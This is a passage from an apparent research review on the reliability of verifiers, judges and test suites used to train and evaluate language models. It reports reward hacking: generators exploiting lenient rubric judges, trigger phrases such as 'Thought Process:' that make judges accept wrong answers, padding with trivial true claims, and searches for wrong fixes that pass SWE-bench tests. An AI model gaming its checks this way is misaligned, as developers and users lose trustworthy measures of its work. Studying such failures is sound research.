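The full system replaces the phases with a learned decision. A 4-billion-parameter model scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best. The small model was trained on GPT-5.6's ratings of about 30,000 actions.

| Agent and checking | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, none | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
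| MiniMax-M2.7, every step, untrained 4B model | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, selected steps, untrained 4B model | 12.6% | 76.9% | 1.20 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, selected steps, trained 4B model | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, none | 0% | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, every step, untrained 4B model | 100% | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selected steps, trained 4B model | 3.6% | 74.3% | 1.13 |

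Training the small model mainly reduced the number of checks. The untrained version solved almost as many tasks with MiniMax-M2.7. The DeepSeek results are a fairer test because the researchers chose the MiniMax threshold using 202 of the same 500 tasks, but applied a fixed threshold to DeepSeek without tuning it for each version. The table treats the 4B model as free, which is reasonable next to a much larger agent but understates the cost of any method that calls the 4B model often.

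Extra checks sometimes made the agent worse. On those 202 tasks, which the researchers picked because their outcomes varied between runs, a simpler trained version solved 72.3% when it checked 0.5% of the steps and 67.2% when it checked all of them. The agent solved 68.5% without any checks. Adding correct tests never hurts accuracy, because a correct test can't reject a correct program. But each check by a fallible judge gives it another chance to replace a good action with a worse one. The researchers suggest that their judge learned from clearly different actions by several models but then had to choose between similar actions by one model.

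### Fact-checking with fewer verifier calls

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models* (Prakash, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, compares selective with exhaustive checking of factual claims. Unlike in biography checking, the system receives a single claim and some retrieved evidence, and must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is itself conflicting. For example, one claim is that local property taxes pay for 80% of the school budget in Newark, but according to the evidence, their share is 10.3%.

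A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, writes up to 15 explanations, each with a verdict. A fine-tuned copy of the same model, called the verifier, scores how well each explanation and verdict fit the claim, and the system returns the verdict with the highest score. The verifier looks nothing up, so it is closer to a reward model than to RLAC's validator. "Exhaustive" here means scoring all 15 explanations, and Prakash tested two ways to do less:

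- **Adaptive stopping** scores explanations as they arrive and stops once the best score for one verdict is far enough above the best score for any other. If only one verdict has appeared, it stops after five explanations.
- **Selective verification** also chooses which explanation to score next. For each claim, it fits a simple linear model to the scores so far, predicts the remaining ones, and sends the most promising explanation to the verifier.

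In one of the thesis's examples, the first three explanations got scores of 0.987 for "conflicting", 0.153 for "refutes" and 0.043 for "supports". The top two scores are 0.834 apart, so further explanations are unlikely to change the answer.

The main test used 2,495 claims from QuanTemp, a dataset of claims that involve numbers and dates.

| Method | Explanations written | Verifier calls | Running time |
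|---|---|---|---|
| Score all 15 | 37,425 | 37,098 | 19.7 hours |
| Adaptive stopping | 22,915 | 22,719 | 11.4 hours |
| Selective verification | 24,255 | 20,582 | 12.4 hours |

Selective verification made 45% fewer verifier calls than exhaustive checking, but it took longer overall than adaptive stopping. It needs a pool of explanations to choose from, and it spent more time writing extra explanations than it saved on scoring. Ranking the two methods by verifier calls alone would therefore put the slower one first, which is a reason for caution about RLAC's call counts as well.

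Accuracy changed little. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, was 51.5 with exhaustive checking and 49.4 with adaptive stopping, and selective verification scored in a similar range. A separate run of exhaustive checking with the same limit of 15 scored 49.1, so the two-point drop is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method.

Prakash also fixed the pool of explanations and the number of verifier calls to isolate the effect of how explanations are chosen. The table gives Macro-F1 with ten calls for a pool of up to 50 explanations. ClaimDecomp is a smaller dataset, with 200 test claims.

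| How the system chose ten explanations | QuanTemp, 500 claims | ClaimDecomp, 200 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model's predictions | 50.7 | 45.6 |
| In the order written | 49.8 | 42.8 |
| At random | 45.4 | 45.0 |

The linear model scored highest on both datasets, but its lead over the better baseline is less than one point on each and may be noise. If the generator writes every explanation from the same prompt and with the same settings, their order contains no information, so taking the first ten should work as well as taking ten at random. Yet these two baselines differ by 4.4 points on QuanTemp and by 2.2 points in the opposite direction on ClaimDecomp, and differences of this size are probably noise.

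The quality of the verifier mattered far more than the choice of what to verify. Replacing the fine-tuned verifier with DeepSeek-R1 7B, which received only written instructions, lowered the exhaustive method's score from 51.5 to 41.5. A majority vote among the explanations, with no verifier, scored 41.0.

### A longer first attempt

Computing time used for checks could instead be used to generate longer answers. *Think Again or Think Longer?* compares the two on mathematics problems. With a limit of 4,096 tokens for its first attempt, Qwen3-4B solved 59.0% of 500 problems. Having it recheck about half its answers raised this to 76.3%, at an average of 7,104 tokens per problem. Doubling the first limit without rechecking gave 76.0% with 5,124 tokens. Many of the original failures were answers cut off by the token limit, so much of the benefit of rechecking probably came from letting the model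 finish.

The result may not hold for checks that bring in new information. A generator that writes for longer can complete an unfinished calculation, but it can't run its program or look up a fact. A fair test for code or factual text would give the generator as much extra computing time as the critic and validator use.

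## Audits: how often the checkers are wrong

Every result so far depends on a checker to judge which claims are true or which programs are correct, and checkers can accept wrong outputs or reject right ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of these mistakes in checkers used for reinforcement learning. They conclude that which mistake a checker usually makes depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its general type. Their figures for three checkers of mathematics answers show how much this varies.

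| Checker | Wrong answers accepted ($a$) | Right answers rejected ($b$) | $1-a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that compares the final answer with a key | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

If the checkers' mistakes were random, they would shrink the reward gap between right and wrong answers by the factor in the last column. The rule rejects right answers in an unexpected format. The language model handles more formats but accepts a third of the wrong answers. The reward model was tested on different data, with artificially corrupted wrong answers, so its low false-positive rate may not hold for mistakes that models make naturally.

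### One fact, several claims

A claim checker can distort a score before it judges anything, because the result depends on how it splits the text. The sentence about Aaron Kwok that Wu and colleagues use as an example calls him a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor with a talent for both music and film. These are the seven claims that they expect a language model might extract from it:

1. He is a singer.
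2. He is an actor.
3. He is a Hong Kong singer.
4. He is a Hong Kong actor.
5. He is a renowned Hong Kong singer.
6. He is a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor.
7. He has versatile talent in music and film.

A single mistake in the sentence can therefore make two to five claims false. The table shows the effect on the FActScore of a biography with 30 claims. It counts the seventh claim as false if he did not sing or did not act.

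| Detail that is false | Claims that fail | Loss in FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| He is a singer | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 0.17 |
| He is an actor | 2, 4, 6, 7 | 0.13 |
| He is from Hong Kong | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.13 |
| He is renowned | 5, 6 | 0.07 |

A wrong birth date that produces one claim would cost only 0.03, although many readers would consider it just as serious.

Overlap can also raise a score. A biography with 20 true claims and ten false ones scores 0.67. If the generator phrases its safest facts so that they split into ten more true claims, the score rises to 0.75, though all ten errors remain. Wu and colleagues don't measure how often real biographies split this way, or whether any generator learned to exploit it. The nearest evidence comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. When they rewarded detail but not relevance, their generator padded its answers with correct but irrelevant statements.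 Those statements were trivial rather than repeated, but they show that a generator can find easy true claims when these raise its reward.

RLAC's training reward is less affected by this problem. Restating a true fact barely helps a biography pass, because the critic searches for a false claim. But the final test still uses FActScore, so overlapping claims can distort the reported scores of every method.

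### False claims that the checker accepts

FActScore also misjudges individual claims. The human check by Tian and colleagues, in which FActScore overstated accuracy, puts a lower limit on the share of false claims that the checker accepted. If a share $F$ of the claims is false, then

$$\text{FActScore} - \text{true accuracy} = aF - b(1-F),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the false-positive and false-negative rates, as before. Since $b$ cannot be negative, $a$ must be at least the overstatement divided by $F$.

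| | FActScore | Human-measured accuracy | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.669 | 0.582 | at least 21% |
| After training | 0.921 | 0.846 | at least 49% |

This assumes that both scores cover the same claims and that the human checkers were right. The limits don't prove that the error rate rose, since the rate before training could have been well above 21%. But a rise would be unsurprising, because training removes the errors the checker catches, so the errors it misses make up more of what remains.

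An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the errors left in a trained model's output. FActScore counted about three false claims in each of RLAC's best eight-sentence biographies. If it accepted half of the false claims and rejected no true ones, the real number would be about six. RLAC's critic can't correct this, because it gets no reward for pointing out a false claim that the validator accepts.

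### Tests that accept wrong programs

The best-known audit of a test suite is EvalPlus, from the 2023 paper *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* It expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, which lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9% because some programs that had passed every original test failed on the added inputs.

The audit also found mistakes in about 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions, or roughly 18 of 164. RLAC relies on reference solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model. Those solutions probably contain mistakes too, even after passing the available tests, since people made this many when writing a small benchmark by hand.

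Adding tests can also introduce mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of MBPP, the other set of short Python problems in the RLAC experiments. Of the base-model programs that an extended suite rejected, the original suite had accepted 15.3%. When the auditors inspected programs that only the original suite had accepted, about half were wrong, so the extended suite had also rejected some correct programs.

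The tests for larger software tasks have similar gaps. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent has to fix a real fault in an existing project, and the project's tests decide whether the fix works. One group built an automated attacker to look for fixes that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% with repeated attempts. These figures measure how often a deliberate search succeeds, not how often ordinary solutions are wrong. They are therefore more relevant to training, where a generator also searches for whatever earns the reward.

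### Tests that reject correct programs

In an audit of the same benchmark, published in February 2026, OpenAI found the opposite fault, tests that reject correct solutions. It examined 138 problems, chosen because models often failed to solve them, and reported that at least 59.4% had this fault. Because of that selection, the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. OpenAI also judged about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark, to be broken.

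Benchmark tests that are too lenient raise weak models' scores, and tests that are too strict limit how high a good model can score. The coding-agent results for *SWE-VERIFIER* come from SWE-bench Verified, where its methods often differed by fewer than ten tasks. Faulty tests on 82 problems could easily affect differences that small.

In training, a test that rejects correct code removes a useful signal or rewards a program for matching an unstated detail. Language models often write such tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair a suite were defective and rejected the project's own correct fix. RLAC avoids the most obvious version of this problem because its critic doesn't have to predict outputs, but it can still reject a valid program that behaves differently from the reference solution.

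### Judges that apply a list of criteria

Many questions have no test suite or reference answer, so developers write a list of criteria and ask a language model which ones an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a generator trains against such a judge. This is exhaustive checking by a learned judge, which rules on every criterion without looking anything up.

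The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. During evaluation, a panel of three stronger models from different companies applied the same criteria to the same answers.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. Their exploitation rate is

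$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

| Judge and subject | Agreement with panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
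| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The first three columns of figures describe the judges before training and add up to about 100% in each row, so the error figures are shares of all verdicts. The share of unmet criteria that a judge credits must be higher than the corresponding error figure. If half of the science criteria were unmet, for example, GPT-4o-mini would have credited about 40% of those.

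The exploitation rate is much higher than the original error rate because it covers only new credits, and a generator that is learning to exploit the judge's errors gains credits where the judge is wrong. The rate can also rise even if the number of new false credits stays the same, because the generator makes fewer real improvements once it has made most of those it can.

HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, gives better evidence of harm. With the weak judge, the generator's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

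The strong judge made about one-seventh as many false credits, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions:

- They credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them (36.0%).
- They treated something the answer left unsaid as if it were there (34.6%).
- They accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific point (29.4%).

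A claim checker could make the last mistake too, by accepting a claim because the retrieved passage covers the same subject.

The panel is an imperfect standard. Its members' F1 scores against human graders averaged around 80%, and models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A unanimous rejection by three judges is therefore weaker evidence than three independent rejections would be.

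Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the criteria in the generator's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the criteria are removed. The difference shrinks as the generator learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. It could therefore help identify when to stop training, which the training judge's reward never did.

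Gupta and Joshi found that even after training with the strong judge, models that compared answers without the criteria chose the untrained generator's answers over the trained one's on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judge applied the criteria fairly well, but the criteria mostly rewarded answers for mentioning things.

### Verifiers that read code without running it

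*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) tests how well language models can judge programs after being trained to do so. Each verifier reads two to five programs for the same competition problem, exactly one of which passes every test, then reasons about them and picks the one it judges correct. Random choice would be right 32.1% of the time.

The researchers trained the verifiers on lists of programs written by weaker generators, in which every wrong program failed at least half of the tests. They then evaluated the verifiers on new problems of the same kind and on three harder variations. In the first, stronger models wrote the programs. In the second, the researchers altered the programs to make wrong ones look better and correct ones look worse. In the third, the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests.

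| Verifier | Ordinary lists | Stronger generators | Misleading changes | Nearly correct rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, long reasoning | 49.6% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 40.7% |
| 7B, long reasoning | 74.8% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 53.1% |
| 14B, short reasoning | 63.5% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 44.2% |
| 14B, long reasoning | 88.0% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 66.8% |

Verifiers did much better when they were larger and when they reasoned at greater length. The largest one still worked well with stronger generators and misleading changes, which suggests that learned judges of code need not be as easy to fool as the reward models that overrated certain bugs in the answer-time experiments. But it chose a wrong program in a third of the lists that included nearly correct ones.

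Those lists matter most for a generator that is already good. The canvas function would probably belong in one of them, because it fails only on some resizes. One test with the right input reveals such a bug, whereas the best verifier here was often wrong even though it could use up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning in training. Such a verifier could be worth using where code is hard to run or has no tests.

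A reward model used in training has to rank wrong programs as well as find the best one. Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an uninformative one. The 14B verifier scored 0.60 on ordinary lists of programs but 0.31 on lists of nearly correct ones. Without ties, a score of 0.31 would mean that the verifier ordered about 65% of pairs correctly. They use this score as a stand-in for usefulness in reinforcement learning, because testing each verifier in a full training run would be expensive and the results would be hard to interpret.

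This study also uses a test suite to judge correctness. The researchers kept only problems whose tests accepted more than 90% of known correct submissions and rejected more than 90% of known wrong ones. The tests can still misjudge some submissions, so some of the verifiers' apparent errors could be errors in the tests.

### RLAC without an outside validator

RLAC's validators have information that the generator lacks, either from Wikipedia or from running code. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) used RLAC without this advantage, as a baseline for training Qwen3.5-9B to interpret people's behaviour, such as whether a speaker in a video is joking. Such questions can't be settled by looking something up or running a program, so the validator was a frozen copy of the same model.

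In their version, the generator gives an answer with a short justification. The critic quotes the part it thinks is wrong and restates the claim. After the usual check that the claim comes from the quoted words, the frozen model receives the claim with the original video or text, but not the generator's answer. It then decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

The table compares this reward with others that use no human labels. It shows accuracy for intentions and preferences, and F1 scores for sentiment and humour, all averaged over three runs.

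| Reward | Intentions | Sentiment | Humour | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.25 | 64.86 | 63.11 | 44.72 |
| Frozen model judges the whole answer | 57.33 | 67.35 | 60.44 | 46.73 |
| Fixed list of criteria | 55.60 | 65.03 | 64.72 | 56.45 |
| RLAC with a frozen copy as validator | 56.75 | 67.15 | 61.96 | 55.27 |
| Comparative evidence | 58.48 | 70.93 | 69.46 | 75.38 |

RLAC improved three of the four scores and lowered the fourth by about a point, so it did better than the biography run with random verdicts. But on intentions and sentiment it did no better than asking the frozen model whether the whole answer was right. The critic's choice of claim seems to have added little there, though it may have helped on preferences, where RLAC scored 8.5 points higher.

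The last row, the researchers' own method, shows that the lack of an outside validator was not the only problem. This method uses the same frozen model to check evidence. It takes two competing answers, writes several observations that would favour one over the other, and checks each against the video or text. On training examples, a single observation pointed to the right answer only 54% of the time for sentiment and 56% for humour, where guessing would be right about half the time. Combining 12 observations raised this to 69% and 66%. RLAC makes one check per answer in this study, so it cannot compensate for a weak validator by combining checks.

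These results transfer only partly to factual text and code. The frozen model can check a social judgment against the video or conversation, but a biography doesn't contain the evidence for its own claims. A frozen copy of the generator would have to rely on what it learned in training, so it would tend to share the generator's factual errors. On the other hand, the social task is harder to validate, because a person's mood is more ambiguous than the place where Amina Wadud led a prayer.

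The critic can attack any claim in the justification, but the final test grades only the answer. A generator could therefore earn more reward by writing safer justifications without getting more answers right.

Ong and colleagues also changed the training. They used GRPO instead of DPO, trained the critic on one example per clip to limit the cost, and tested the last generator instead of picking the best saved version, as they did for the lists of criteria. Most importantly, they did not test RLAC with an independent validator on the same tasks. The study shows that RLAC can make modest gains over five rounds without one, but not how much better it would have done with one.

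### Which mistakes do most damage

In theory, a checker's mistakes do more damage when a generator can learn to trigger them than when they are random, and the experiments that Gupta and Joshi collect largely support this. Frequent random mistakes sometimes lowered a model's performance by only a few points, while a mistake with a simple trigger could destroy it.

| Mistake in the reward | Score after training | With a correct reward |
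|---|---|---|
| Rewards flipped for 40% of questions | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted if they open with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 85.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted if they contain "python" | 0.6% | 85.6% |

The first row comes from a mathematics benchmark and the other two from a controlled experiment on arithmetic by Egashira and colleagues. They found that the damage depended on how often the trigger appeared at the start of training and how much extra reward it brought. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage because it brought too little extra reward.

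Real judges also have triggers. In one case, a judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase about reasoning, and 94% of the generator's outputs became the two words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted.

Random mistakes in the reward can harm training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, and in another experiment, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The direction of the mistakes can also matter. In a code experiment with $1-a-b$ fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when mistakes mostly rejected correct programs, 14.6 when they mostly accepted wrong ones, and 20.8 with a correct reward. The simple noise formula predicts no difference between the first two.

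Yet lenient test suites may do less harm in training than these results suggest. When a generator trained on MBPP's original tests, the missing cases raised its training reward by 8.4 points but changed its accuracy on other problems by only 0.2 points. The number of wrong programs that passed also did not grow over 800 steps. The generator apparently never found a general way to exploit the gaps. Unlike a phrase that fools a judge on every problem, a missing test for, say, negative numbers helps with only one.

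RLAC trains its critic, which makes the critic's gaps harder to exploit than a frozen critic's. But the validator stays fixed in both RLAC and FactTune-FS, so training does not change which false claims it accepts.

Using a more reliable checker helps if it is done often enough. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect checker on every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the generator kept producing the trigger. Another group retrained its judges to reject the phrases that had fooled them, which prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

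Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a generator, 44 use a Qwen model, and several central results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects across studies, not their exact size, because the set-ups differ so much. They recommend measuring both error rates at the start and end of training, using the generator's own outputs. Wu and colleagues don't report error rates for either of their validators.
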